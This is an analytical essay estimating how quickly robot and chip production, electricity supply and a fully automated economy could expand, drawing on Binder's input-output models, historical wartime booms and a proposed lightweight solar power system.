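Batteries and cameras would not limit robot production. Battery makers produce about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of storage a year, so ten million robots with two-kilowatt-hour batteries would use 1% of it. Most robot motors need rare-earth magnets. If each humanoid contained three kilograms, ten million would need 30,000 tonnes, or roughly a tenth of world production. China makes most of these magnets and restricts their export, so manufacturers elsewhere could run short even if global production were sufficient.

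Reducers could soon limit production at Tesla's Fremont line. If Optimus used as many reducers as the simple humanoid in the table, building a million robots a year would take twice the world's present output of planetary and cycloidal reducers. But Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think hands this complex could require three or more times as many reducers per robot. Many warehouse and factory jobs could be done with simpler hands, and better software can make up for some of their limitations.

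Reducers are hard to make, but much easier than chips, because they require precision in micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need dust-free rooms. Present expansion plans could quadruple output by 2030, and Denain and Rivière think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand jumped.

| Assumption | Humanoids per year by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Reducer makers follow present plans | 1.5–3 million |
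| Demand jumps, and reducer output grows 10- to 30-fold | 5–15 million |
| Demand jumps, and production speeds up as it did in wartime | 10–30 million |

The first two ranges are what the supply of reducers would allow. Taking factories and parts together, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million robots a year clearly achievable after a jump in demand at the end of 2027, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Making more than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably require robots with simple hands. Other types of robot could add to this, and Denain and Rivière's central estimate for four-legged robots is 8 to 15 million a year.

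Even 10 million humanoids would replace only about 1% of the world's workers if each did the work of four people by running day and night, as Binder assumes. The robots could help build the next factories faster, but people would still do most physical work during this first stage.

### Could car factories make a billion robots?

In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), Benjamin Todd gave a much higher estimate. He wrote that converted car factories could be making a billion robots a year, perhaps in less than five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, with a total mass of 135 million tonnes at 1.5 tonnes each. If factories could turn half that mass into 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million a year.

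Todd also expects robots to get much cheaper. Each doubling of solar panel production has cut costs by about 20%, and he applies the same rate to humanoids, which cost about $100,000 when he wrote. After ten doublings, a thousandfold increase in output, they would cost about $10,000. At ten million robots a year, the price would be about $13,000, less than half the $30,000 in Binder's model. Todd thinks it could eventually fall to $2,000, because a humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car. Cost would therefore probably not stop companies from buying robots, although they would pay more while robots were scarce.

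The figure of a billion robots is harder to defend. Assembling a machine takes time and space for each part, regardless of weight. Denain and Rivière found that humanoids need about as much factory space as cars. If so, converting the entire car industry would yield about 80 million humanoids a year. Making a billion would also require 2,000 times the present output of planetary and cycloidal reducers. Todd acknowledged that a shortage of some part, such as a sensor, might hold production back.

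Todd notes that without car factories, increasing production from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if it doubled annually. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times as fast as past ones. That is possible once AI can design parts and robots can build factories, but he gives no calculation to support his guess.

### How much computing a worker needs

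Copying an AI program costs almost nothing, but every copy needs its own share of a processor while it runs. Each automated worker, whether it does office work or controls a robot, therefore adds to the demand for chips. In Binder's model, one $425,000 server replaces about 130 workers. He gets that number by comparing computers with the human brain:

1. Carlsmith's central estimate is that 10¹⁵ calculations per second would be enough to match a brain.
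2. An employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one takes 0.23 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second on average.
3. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can do about 30 × 10¹⁵, and 30 divided by 0.23 is about 130.

Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match a human brain runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a factor of 10,000. The cost of replacing all of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States depends almost entirely on where in this range the true value lies.

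| Calculations per second to match a brain | Workers replaced per server | Servers for 160 million workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 13,000 | 12,000 | $5 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 130 | 1.2 million | $520 billion |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.3 | 120 million | $52 trillion |

At the central estimate, the servers would contain about ten million chips and cost 2% as much as all the country's private equipment and buildings. At the top of the range, they would cost nearly twice as much as all that capital.

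Binder's figure for the server is also generous, because it is close to the top speed Nvidia advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers. For other calculations the top speed is about half that, and real programs usually run slower. More importantly, Carlsmith estimated how much hardware could be enough with the right software, but nobody knows whether the first AI able to do every job would be that efficient. It might need less computing than a brain for some tasks and much more for others.

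### The argument over chips

Some readers of Binder's first essay thought chips could limit growth more than he allowed. One had expected that doubling leading-edge chip production would be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and that doubling chip production every year with present technology would be difficult. This reader still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion was likely.

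Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, even if computing costs much more than he expects, and that the economy can start more chip plants if they take a long time to build. He accepted that growth could slow severely if computing cost a thousand times more, though he thought this would not last. He acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail, and that a shortage could be hidden inside one of the larger industries in his tables.

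The critic answered that money might not be enough to expand such a complex industry so quickly, and suggested that chips might hold back the fourth doubling rather than the first. Another reader said that manufacturers could expand production of older types of chips much more easily than production of the most advanced ones.

Part of this disagreement is about timing. Binder's growth rate is for an economy whose industries are already in balance, and his reply is strong in that case. A chip plant takes 19 months to build at Taiwanese speed, and perhaps another year to reach full production. An economy that doubled every year would be almost six times as large by then, so companies would have to start building almost six times the chip capacity they needed at the time. But data centres make up only 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and chips are about half of their equipment,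 so the economy could afford to spend several times as much on chips.

The reply is weaker for the first few doublings, when companies can buy only what existing suppliers make. Leading-edge chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. It sold 44 in 2024, 48 in 2025, and roughly 300 in total. To double the number in use within one year, it would have to make about six times as many as in 2025, and its suppliers, such as the German mirror maker Zeiss, would have to increase their output to match.

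Chipmakers could work around a shortage of EUV lithography machines. They could make AI chips on the EUV machines that now produce phone and laptop processors, and design chips that do more calculations per piece of silicon. They could also use older methods. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 chip, from 2020, without EUV machines, and it does about a third as many calculations per second as the H100. Building about three A100s in place of each H100 would use more electricity and require more of the older lithography machines, of which ASML sells over 100 a year.

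The memory shortage of 2026 is a useful test of how quickly high prices can raise production. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make nearly all of it. As data centres bought more, prices of ordinary computer memory more than doubled within months. Yet Micron forecast that the industry would ship only about 20% more memory in 2026, because its clean rooms were full and new ones take years to build. The makers moved production towards AI customers, which left less for phones and personal computers. Some of the delay arose because memory companies had chosen to cut investment after heavy losses in 2023. Still, the shortage supports the critic's view of the first two or three years, because very high prices changed who got the memory much faster than they increased the supply.

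### Which shortage would come first?

For physical work, robots would probably run short before chips. A humanoid working around the clock needs computing power equivalent to a whole brain, so one server could control about 30. Ten million robots would need about 2.7 million H100 chips, or eight million if the servers ran at a third of their rated speed. Chipmakers already produce AI chips by the million, while the world's factories could make enough reducers for only half a million humanoids a year. Office work needs no robot bodies, so a shortage of chips or memory could limit its automation immediately.

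After a few doublings, chips would probably limit robot production more than reducers would. Reducer factories are precision machine shops, and robots could help build and run many more of them within months. Chip plants take longer and depend on more specialised suppliers. If robot production doubled every year from ten million, it would reach 80 million after three years and need at least 21 million new chips that year, in addition to those for office work. Companies would have to start building many of the necessary chip plants while robot production was still below 20 million a year.

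If matching a brain takes 100 times as much computing as Carlsmith's central estimate, the supply of chips would limit physical work too. Ten million robots would then need 270 million H100s, and most robots would stand idle until chipmakers designed much more efficient chips.

An economy that doubled in a matter of weeks would grow too fast for the robot and chip industries as they work now. A wafer spends 90 days in an advanced chip plant. If the economy doubled every three weeks, it would grow about 20-fold in that time, so each day its plants would have to start wafers for about 20 times as many new robots and office programs as the economy was adding that day.

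## How long would today's economy take to reach its top speed?

The maximum balanced growth rate applies to an economy that already makes the fastest-growing mix of products, but today's economies are far from that mix. Machinery is about 1% of American output and would have to reach 17%, so it must double about four more times than everything else. Most other output is services and consumer goods, which can't be used to build factories. Even if robots could do every job tomorrow, the machine makers would first have to expand their own industry. Binder modelled this transition and expects electricity supply to take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

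### A fast sector inside a slow economy

Binder starts with a simplified case. Investors spend part of each year's GDP on factories that robots run entirely, and these factories use everything they make to build more of the same. The automated sector then grows both by reinvesting its own output and by receiving new equipment from the rest of the economy. Suppose it grows at the rate *g* on its own, investors add a fraction *i* of GDP each year, and each dollar of yearly output takes *k* dollars of capital. If the old economy stays the same size, the new sector matches its output after

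*t = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/i)* years.

The time depends only logarithmically on the amount invested, so that amount matters much less than the growth rate. Americans put about 13% of GDP into buildings, equipment and housing, and Binder takes this as roughly the most that investors could divert. Total output would double in about five years if they diverted that much, and in about twelve if they diverted only 0.1% of GDP. The difference is about seven years because the smaller sector would have to double about seven more times to catch up, and each doubling would take about a year.

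*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the stock of robots could at first grow faster than robots earn back their cost, because investors would bring in outside money until the market was saturated. The number of robots could therefore double every few months while total industrial output hardly changed.

This simple case assumes that the old economy can supply whatever the new factories need. In reality, a billion dollars' worth of haircuts and insurance policies cannot be turned into machine tools of equal value. Binder's main model accounts for this.

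### The turnpike

The main model uses the same American tables as the growth-rate calculations, but with 71 industries instead of 398, because the full version would take too long to solve. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can exceed its capacity, and new equipment has to come from what remains after the economy has supplied its factories, replaced worn-out machines and provided people with as much as they consume today. Foreign trade stays at its present level.

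The planner also needs a goal, but the answer mostly doesn't depend on which one Binder chose. This follows from a result that the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named the turnpike theorem in 1958, after America's toll motorways. A driver on a long trip heads for the motorway, even if it is a little out of the way, and leaves it only near the destination. Similarly, the best route to almost any distant economic goal runs through the fastest-growing mix of industries.

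Suppose a government wants as many houses as possible in ten years. If the stock of machines can double every year, the government will get far more houses by expanding mines, steelworks and machine shops for most of the decade and switching to houses near the end than by building houses from the start. If it wanted aeroplanes instead, it would spend most of the decade in much the same way. Binder therefore doesn't need to know what the machines' owners want, as long as they want it far enough in the future. The theorem has little bearing on short-term goals, and a government that needed electricity by next winter would just build power stations.

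### Why electricity comes last

Binder measures the whole economy's size by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because everything needs energy and utilities are the slowest to expand of the industries that matter most for growth. The table shows how many years utilities take to reach each size if robots and computing cost as much as expected and new plants start operating immediately.

| Plant hours | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
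|---|---|---|---|
| Present hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Emergency hours | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

At emergency hours, the second doubling takes 1.4 years and the third takes 1.1 years. By then the economy has almost reached its fastest-growing mix, with which it doubles in about a year. Free labour would make little difference. At present hours, it would shorten the first doubling from 4.3 years to 4.1.

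Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States now makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. A small shift of resources is enough to double a small industry. Utilities are already a large industry, so redirecting resources to them gains less. They also need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output. That equipment has to come from machinery and construction companies, which need much of their own output to expand.

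Construction time slows the start further. Binder estimates that new capital would take an average of 0.3 to 0.5 years to start producing, which lengthens the first doubling at emergency hours from 2.4 years to about four. The delay slows the first doubling more than it slows steady growth because the planner begins with no new plants under construction, and often has to wait for a machine-tool factory before it can equip the factory that will make parts for power stations.

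Scrapping existing buildings and equipment would help little. The American economy has about $50 trillion of them, much of it in housing, shops, offices and hospitals. Binder let the planner demolish any of this and reuse the components, but that saved a few months at most, even when he assumed an unrealistically high share of the value could be recovered. People are using most of these buildings, and houses can't be turned into power stations. Postponing purchases of cars and other durable goods makes almost no difference either, since they account for less than 2% of consumption.

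Binder expects the transition to feel like a shortage at first. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheap. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories for a while because there would not yet be enough robots. In the model, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. The 20 million figure is roughly compatible with Denain and Rivière's estimate of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year after a jump in demand.

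Four years is probably too short for an economy that keeps its present methods. The model's planner knows years in advance what every industry will need, while real companies have to guess what their customers and suppliers will build. The model also has only 71 industries, so it leaves out shortages of particular products, such as precision gears or transformer steel. Better production methods would shorten the time, and so would any shift towards robots and machinery before full automation arrived.

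### How much would people save?

Keeping consumption at today's level is demanding, because people get no richer while output multiplies. The share of output they save passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption down for so long, so he also tried fixed saving rates. The table shows how many years utilities take to double at emergency hours, followed by the years they take to quadruple.

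| Share of output saved | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 2.4, then 3.8 | 4.1, then 6.0 | 5.6, then 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then more than 10 |

Saving more than about 70% brings no further gain, because the machine makers can't expand any faster. Without lags, utilities would double in less than six years even if people saved only 20%. Low saving slows later doublings more. With a half-year lag, cutting the saving rate from the maximum to 30% adds about a year to the first doubling and lengthens the second from 1.9 years to 3.2.

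For an economy that has already reached its fastest-growing mix, economists have a standard formula for the best rate of saving, which goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey. If the maximum growth rate is *G*, the economy should grow at

*(G − ρ)/η*,

where *ρ* measures how much less people value the future than the present, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. If *ρ* is close to zero and *η* is 1, people should save nearly everything. If *η* is 2, they should save about half. Most estimates lie between these values, and in a survey of more than 200 economists the average was 1.35.

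With typical values, and accounting for poorer ores and building times, Binder gets a doubling time of 2.2 years at emergency hours and 1.2 years running nonstop. If owners reinvested everything, these would fall to 14 months and nine months. In his more recent article, he gets 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, and the goods and services reaching people would also double every 20 months. All these estimates depend on how safe people feel, because someone who expects a war or a catastrophe within ten years has little reason to save for the years after that.

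Rivalry could push saving well above the rate the formula gives. If two countries of equal size each have a maximum growth rate of 0.8, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. The second may then feel it has to save more to avoid falling under its rival's power. Binder argues that companies and governments would reinvest most of their output for this reason. This is plausible while both sides expect a long contest. If they expected to fight soon, they would build weapons, which, like consumer goods, don't add to growth.

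A planner can order industries to invest, but in a market somebody has to supply the money. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) studies the risk that automation could undermine its own funding. Workers' savings pay for part of today's investment, so if machines reduced wages quickly, those savings would shrink before the machines' owners had saved enough to replace them. Edhan and Hellman define "automation breakaway" as the point at which income from machines and AI can pay for all further automation. An advance in automation can bring that point closer even if it slightly lowers total output, provided it shifts enough income to owners who save more than workers do.

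In Caballero's (2026) *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, AI also shifts income to people who save a lot. In his model, the same economy can settle at either a low or a high level of capital, and the high level sustains itself once reached. But investors who value companies correctly at the low level would not pay enough to start the transition. Starting it requires a period of excessive optimism, which can leave a permanently larger capital stock even after prices fall.

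Neither paper estimates how many years any of this would take, but both problems become less serious as returns rise. If a robot could earn back its price in six weeks, investors would probably buy one even without a bubble. In the simplified model, scarce funding would delay fast growth by some years but not prevent it, since even 0.1% of GDP is enough to start.

### The fastest expansions so far

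Past booms provide a rough check on these figures. Single industries have often doubled in about a year, but whole economies have taken at least four years to double.

| Expansion | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| US war goods, 1939–43 | About 35-fold in 4 years | 9 months |
| US aircraft, 1939–44 | 28-fold in 5 years | 1 year |
| Capital spending by the five largest US technology firms, 2025–26 | About twofold in a year (forecast) | 1 year |
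| Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars | – | About 2 years |
| US steel, 1939–43 | Twofold in 4 years | 4 years |
| US total output, 1940–43 | 18% a year | 4 years |
| China's electricity production, 2004–07 | 14% a year | 5 years |
| South Korea's capital stock, at its fastest | 13% a year | 5½ years |
| US private manufacturing capital, 1941–48 | 3.9% a year | 18 years |

The American war economy resembled Binder's model in some ways. Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt report in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* that war goods rose from 2% of output in 1939 to 40% in 1943. Existing factories switched to new products. A maker of burial vaults produced bombs, and silverware companies made surgical instruments. Inflation-adjusted consumption still rose every year from 1942. Almost all the war goods came from higher total output and cuts in civilian investment.

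Total output grew much more slowly than war production, although conditions were unusually favourable. Unemployment was still about 17% at the end of the 1930s and many factories were partly idle, so the first orders needed few new plants. Even so, annual growth in total output had fallen to 8% by 1944. Aircraft output rose 28-fold while steel output only doubled. Aircraft makers could expand so quickly because they started small and could take metal from other users, such as the car industry, which had used 18% of the country's steel in 1939. An industry as large as steel cannot expand this way, because there is no larger industry to take its materials from.

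Even with government control, coordination took years to get right. Losman and colleagues describe how a system of priority ratings became more confusing as officials added to it, and how its 1942 replacement soon showed serious defects. A third system, which allocated copper, aluminium and steel directly, solved most of the problems by the end of 1943. AI planners could probably have found a workable system sooner, but they too would have needed accurate information about what each factory could produce, which the government lacked at first.

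War production also did little to build the kind of industry that makes more industry. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, calculates that private manufacturing capital grew only 3.9% a year between 1941 and 1948. That figure leaves out factories the government still owned in 1948, so wartime building was faster than it suggests. He also finds that manufacturing productivity fell by about 0.55% a year in those years. Companies had learned to make bombers and cargo ships in huge numbers, and those skills were of little use once the orders stopped, a kind of loss that Binder's model doesn't include.

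South Korea and China are better examples of sustained investment. Both invested a large share of their output, and both moved millions of workers from farms into factories, so labour was less scarce than in rich countries. Their growth still fell far short of Binder's maximum rates. But they had to train and pay their workers, few of their plants ran day and night, and much of their investment went into housing and roads.

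Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years at some stage, according to Forethought. They grew by taking a growing share of glass, metal, chips and factory workers from a much larger economy. These examples show that manufacturers can sustain that pace for a product people want, but they don't show that the manufacturers' suppliers' suppliers could all grow that fast at the same time.

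The present boom in AI data centres has the same limitation. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. The 2025 total was more than 1% of American GDP, so investors are willing to fund expansion on this scale before they know what it will earn. But some of the increase in spending reflects higher prices, for example for memory chips, rather than more physical output.

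Electricity is one of the main difficulties, as one would expect from Binder's model. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* describes hundreds of planned data centres that would each need more than 300 megawatts, and many would need over a gigawatt. They would often need this power within two or three years. Utilities have never had to connect such large customers so quickly, and after years of flat demand they are short of equipment and trained workers.

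The first doubling in Binder's model takes four years, which is therefore not especially fast by historical standards. The American economy grew at about that pace during the war, and China's electricity supply grew only slightly slower in the 2000s. The second doubling would take two years, which is faster than any large economy has ever grown. We can't tell from the historical record whether that is possible, because no past economy could manufacture its workers.

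### Before robots can do everything

Binder's four years begin when AI and robots can do every job in production. Automation will probably arrive more gradually, with some industries waiting years for suitable robots while others already use them. Companies also take time to adopt available technology. Binder considers this delay minor compared with the uncertainty about when such capable AI will arrive, and expects companies to take on AI workers more as they hire skilled staff than as they once adopted cars or trains. Gradual automation could also shorten the later transition, because robot makers, power companies and chip plants would have expanded before it began.

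Forethought expects an earlier stage in which AI does the thinking and people do the physical work. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI could watch what they were doing and tell them how to do it better. It could also coordinate large construction projects and change the plan when a delivery was late. This would need no new robots, so it could start as soon as AI was good enough at planning and giving instructions. Forethought estimates that it could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, by multiplying three gains:

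- Workers would become about twice as productive. In studies of mostly manual jobs, people far above average (three standard deviations) produced 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the mean.
- Companies would become about three times as productive, since firms two standard deviations above average produce 1.7 to 3.7 times as much from the same inputs.
- The number of manual workers would double, as people whose office jobs AI had taken over moved into physical work.

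The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to ten. One critic objected that the first gain assumes worker productivity follows a bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than average, and AI could teach everyone to work as they do, the gain would be larger. Another reader expected more than tenfold growth worldwide, because factories in poor countries are much further behind the best ones.

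The reasons to think that ten is too high are stronger. Some of the best firms are productive because they have the best workers, so the first two gains partly overlap. The calculation also ignores the shortage of equipment. In the standard textbook formula, twice as many workers who are each twice as productive would raise output only about 2.5-fold if they had to share the same machines. Tripling the productivity of every company would bring the total to about 7.5-fold. But Binder thinks better management would add little more than 10% in a typical manufacturing industry, and using his figure instead of the tripling gives a total of less than threefold.

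Even a threefold increase would amount to more than one and a half doublings, and it could come before robots were common. It would still require much more steel and electricity, since better instructions can reduce waste but can't cut the metal needed for a car by two-thirds. Human crews would have to build the extra mills and power stations, though AI direction might help them finish sooner than they do today.

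## How fast could an energy system rebuild itself?

Power supply is one of the slowest parts of the economy to double in Binder's model of the transition, and it could keep limiting growth afterwards. Making solar panels, turbines and cables takes energy, so an economy's current energy supply limits how much generating equipment it can add. An economy running on today's solar panels would take well over a year to double. Binder has designed a much lighter solar power system that could double in nine to 23 days, but nobody has built it, and the estimate covers only the energy supply.

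### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a solar panel or power station is how long it must run to produce the energy that went into building it. Suppose a panel takes 100 units of energy to make and produces ten a day, so its payback time is ten days. A thousand such panels produce 10,000 units a day, enough to make 100 more. If all their output goes into new panels, their number grows by about 10% a day and doubles in about a week. In general, an economy that runs on a system with payback time *T* can't sustain a growth rate above

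*g = 1/T*,

so its doubling time is at least 0.693*T*. A real economy would be slower, because it also needs energy for other things.

Solar farms today take several times as long to earn back their cost as to generate the energy used to build them, because most of the price pays for labour and equipment along the supply chain. Full automation would make the labour cheap, but building the farms would still take energy.

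*An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems*, a 2024 report from the US national laboratory NLR, gives an energy payback time of 0.5 to 1.2 years for large American solar farms, with a benchmark of 0.6 years. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives about one year, depending on location. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel*, by the physicist Hans Peter Beck (2026), implies a longer time. It estimates that a Central European solar farm takes 2.0 to 2.2 megawatt-hours to build per kilowatt of panels. At an output of 1.1 to 1.2 megawatt-hours per kilowatt a year, the farm would need 1.7 to 2 years to produce that much energy.

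Some of this spread comes from the weather and some from how researchers count electricity. Life-cycle studies commonly credit a panel with the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, which is two to three times as much energy. Beck and Binder count only the electricity, because an economy that ran on solar power would have no power-station fuel to save.

For other energy sources, Binder finds that published estimates are also around a year. Gas is hard to compare because the result depends on whether researchers count the gas itself as energy invested. Beck does, and finds that a wind and solar system with piped gas as backup returns only 1.2 to 2.6 times the energy invested in it. For growth, the energy needed to drill wells and build pipelines and power stations matters more, since nobody has to manufacture the gas.

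### Growth with today's solar panels

Binder used the American input-output tables to calculate a similar payback time for each industry. For steel, this is how long existing steel plants would take to make all the steel needed to duplicate them, including the steel their suppliers use. He assumed that robots do all the work, that plants run emergency hours and that factories provide nothing for human workers. He then repeated the calculation for an economy that uses electricity instead of fuel and gets it from today's large solar farms.

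| Industry | Payback time with fossil fuels | Payback time with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 30 days | 19 months |
| Oil and gas | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth rate of the whole economy (per year)** | **1.15** | **0.48** |

With fossil fuels, the economy could double in about seven months. This growth rate is higher than the 0.88 given earlier for similar assumptions, apparently because it leaves out building times. With solar electricity, the doubling time rises to 17 months. The payback time for electricity lengthens so much partly because factories today burn fuel for most of their heat, so building a power station takes little electricity, but in a solar economy the panels would have to supply all the energy needed to replace them. In AI Frontiers,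 Binder expects that electrifying the economy at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

Nuclear power would not avoid this slowdown. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, a nuclear-powered economy grows more slowly than one powered by fossil fuels, even after accounting for oil and gas becoming harder to extract. The gap narrows if reactor costs fall as forecasters expect.

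The table also shows that a payback time alone can greatly overstate how fast an economy could grow. In the fossil-fuelled economy, oil and gas have the longest payback time, which by itself would allow a growth rate of 9 per year. The whole economy can grow at only 1.15 per year, because it has to double every product at once and each payback time covers only one. If producing energy required no inputs, the maximum rate would rise only to about 1.5 per year, a doubling every five and a half months, because machine tools, steel and other equipment would then set the limit.

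### The least energy a material can take

To find out how much an energy system could improve, Binder started with the energy needed to make its materials. Iron ore is iron bound to oxygen, and separating the two takes a minimum amount of energy that no invention can reduce. Chemists call this minimum the Gibbs free energy and can calculate it for almost any material from standard tables.

| Material | Energy used today (megajoules per kg) | Thermodynamic minimum |
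|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 7 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Silicon for electronics | 66 | 8 |
| Copper | 37 | Below zero |
| Porcelain | 11 | 0.02 |

One megajoule runs a small electric heater for about 17 minutes. The minimum energy needed to free copper from its ore is below zero because the ore usually contains sulphur, which releases more energy when it burns than freeing the metal requires. Copper still takes a lot of energy in practice, because miners must dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

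Today's figures overstate the room for improvement because they include the heat that power stations waste. An aluminium smelter uses about 15 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram, or 54 megajoules, which is less than twice the minimum. The best ironworks are also within a factor of about two. Decades of engineering have barely changed these ratios, and getting closer to the minimum usually takes extra equipment, such as more stages for recovering heat. In a fast-growing economy, building that equipment could slow growth more than the energy saved would speed it up.

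Better chemistry could cut the energy needed to make materials by perhaps a factor of two to four overall. Using less material can save much more, because a layer a hundredth as thick takes roughly a hundredth of the energy.

### A power station made of plastic film

Ordinary solar panels are heavy because they have to survive decades outdoors. More than 70% of their weight is glass (Sekkat, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment*). An economy that doubled every few weeks would have little use for a 25-year panel, for the same reason that flimsy buildings would suit it better. Binder, with help from the AI model Claude, therefore designed each part of his system to last one year and made it as light as he could.

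The panel is a plastic film that resembles the sheeting farmers lay over vegetable beds. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick is enough. The upper layer captures visible light, and the lower one captures the near-infrared light that passes through. Thin coatings of aluminium oxide keep water out. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, compared with roughly 11 kilograms for an ordinary panel.

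At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. Binder assumes that the film turns 25% of this into electricity and that dust, heat and wiring losses take a fifth of the result, which leaves 40 watts. Making a square metre of film takes about 4.1 megajoules, half of it for the plastic. The film would produce that much energy in 28 hours.

The rest of the system takes longer to return the energy used to build it. Copper cables would carry the current to a converter in the middle of each hectare, which would raise the voltage for transmission. A higher voltage needs less current for the same power, so the line can be much thinner, but it also has to hang higher above the ground. Binder finds that the best compromise is about 500,000 volts, with bare aluminium lines on steel towers, as in many of today's long-distance links.

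Binder chose iron-air batteries to supply power at night. Charging turns iron ore into metallic iron, and discharging lets the iron rust again. These batteries return only about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries. But iron ore takes almost no energy to produce, and lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much manufactured material per unit of energy stored. His design includes enough batteries for about 12 hours of average output.

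With these batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. The cables, converters and lines account for more than six of those days, and the film and batteries for about two each.

| Transmission distance | No storage: today's processes | No storage: minimum | With storage: today's processes | With storage: minimum |
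|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 days | 0.4 | 4.3 days | 1.2 |
| 100 km | 2.7 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 500 km | 6.7 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 | 4.3 | 10.4 | 3.4 |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 | 15.3 | 28.4 | 9.9 |

The "minimum" columns assume that factories make every material with the least energy thermodynamics allows. Over long distances, batteries save energy overall because they let the transmission line carry a steady current. Without them, the line would carry the midday peak and nothing at night. Losses rise with the square of the current, so it would need about two and a half times as much aluminium to keep losses the same.

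Binder's design is one detailed proposal for how the energy supply might double in about a month, as Shulman expects. Binder chose solar because fossil fuels are finite and cause global warming, and reactors take years to build. But he thinks solar, fossil fuel and nuclear plants could all, in principle, produce within days or weeks as much energy as it took to build them.

### Adding delays and factories

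A payback time of ten days would allow the energy supply to double in about seven days if factories could turn energy into working equipment instantly and took no energy to build. Binder corrects for both the production delay and the energy needed to build the factories.

The first correction, for delays in the supply chain, lengthens the doubling time only from seven days to nine. He estimates that, with enough robots and all the factories on one site, an average of 2.4 days would pass between using energy to make equipment and the equipment starting to produce power. Most of that wait is for installation and the next sunrise. Refining copper and nickel takes about a week, but the parts that contain them account for only about 4% of the energy.

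Factories matter more. Binder gives each one a breakeven time, the time it must run before it has processed as much energy as it took to build. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 terajoules to build and each year makes metal that embodies 62 terajoules, so it breaks even after 16 days. Over a normal working life, the energy used to build the cell would be tiny compared with the energy embodied in its aluminium. But in an economy that doubles every 13 days, the average cell is only 19 days old, so building it took almost as much energy as is embodied in all the aluminium it has made so far.

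Let *T* be the payback time without factories. Let *S* be the sum, over all 36 processes in the supply chain, of each process's share of *T* multiplied by its breakeven time. The growth rate then satisfies

*g(T + gS) = 1*.

The term *gS* is the payback time that the factories add, and it rises with the growth rate because faster growth makes the factories younger. For the system with storage and a 1,000-kilometre line, *T* is 10.4 days and *S* is 154 square days, which gives a growth rate of 0.054 per day, or about 20 per year. At that rate, the factories add eight days to the payback time, and the system doubles every 13 days.

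Lastly, Binder includes supply chain delays and factory construction time, which he puts at two to three weeks for most factories and up to five for those with the hottest furnaces.

| Design | Payback time without factories | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transmission, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| No transmission, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
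| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

These doubling times depend less on the design than the payback times do. The simplest system recovers the energy used to build it six times as fast as the one with storage and a long line, but it doubles less than twice as fast because it needs many of the same factories.

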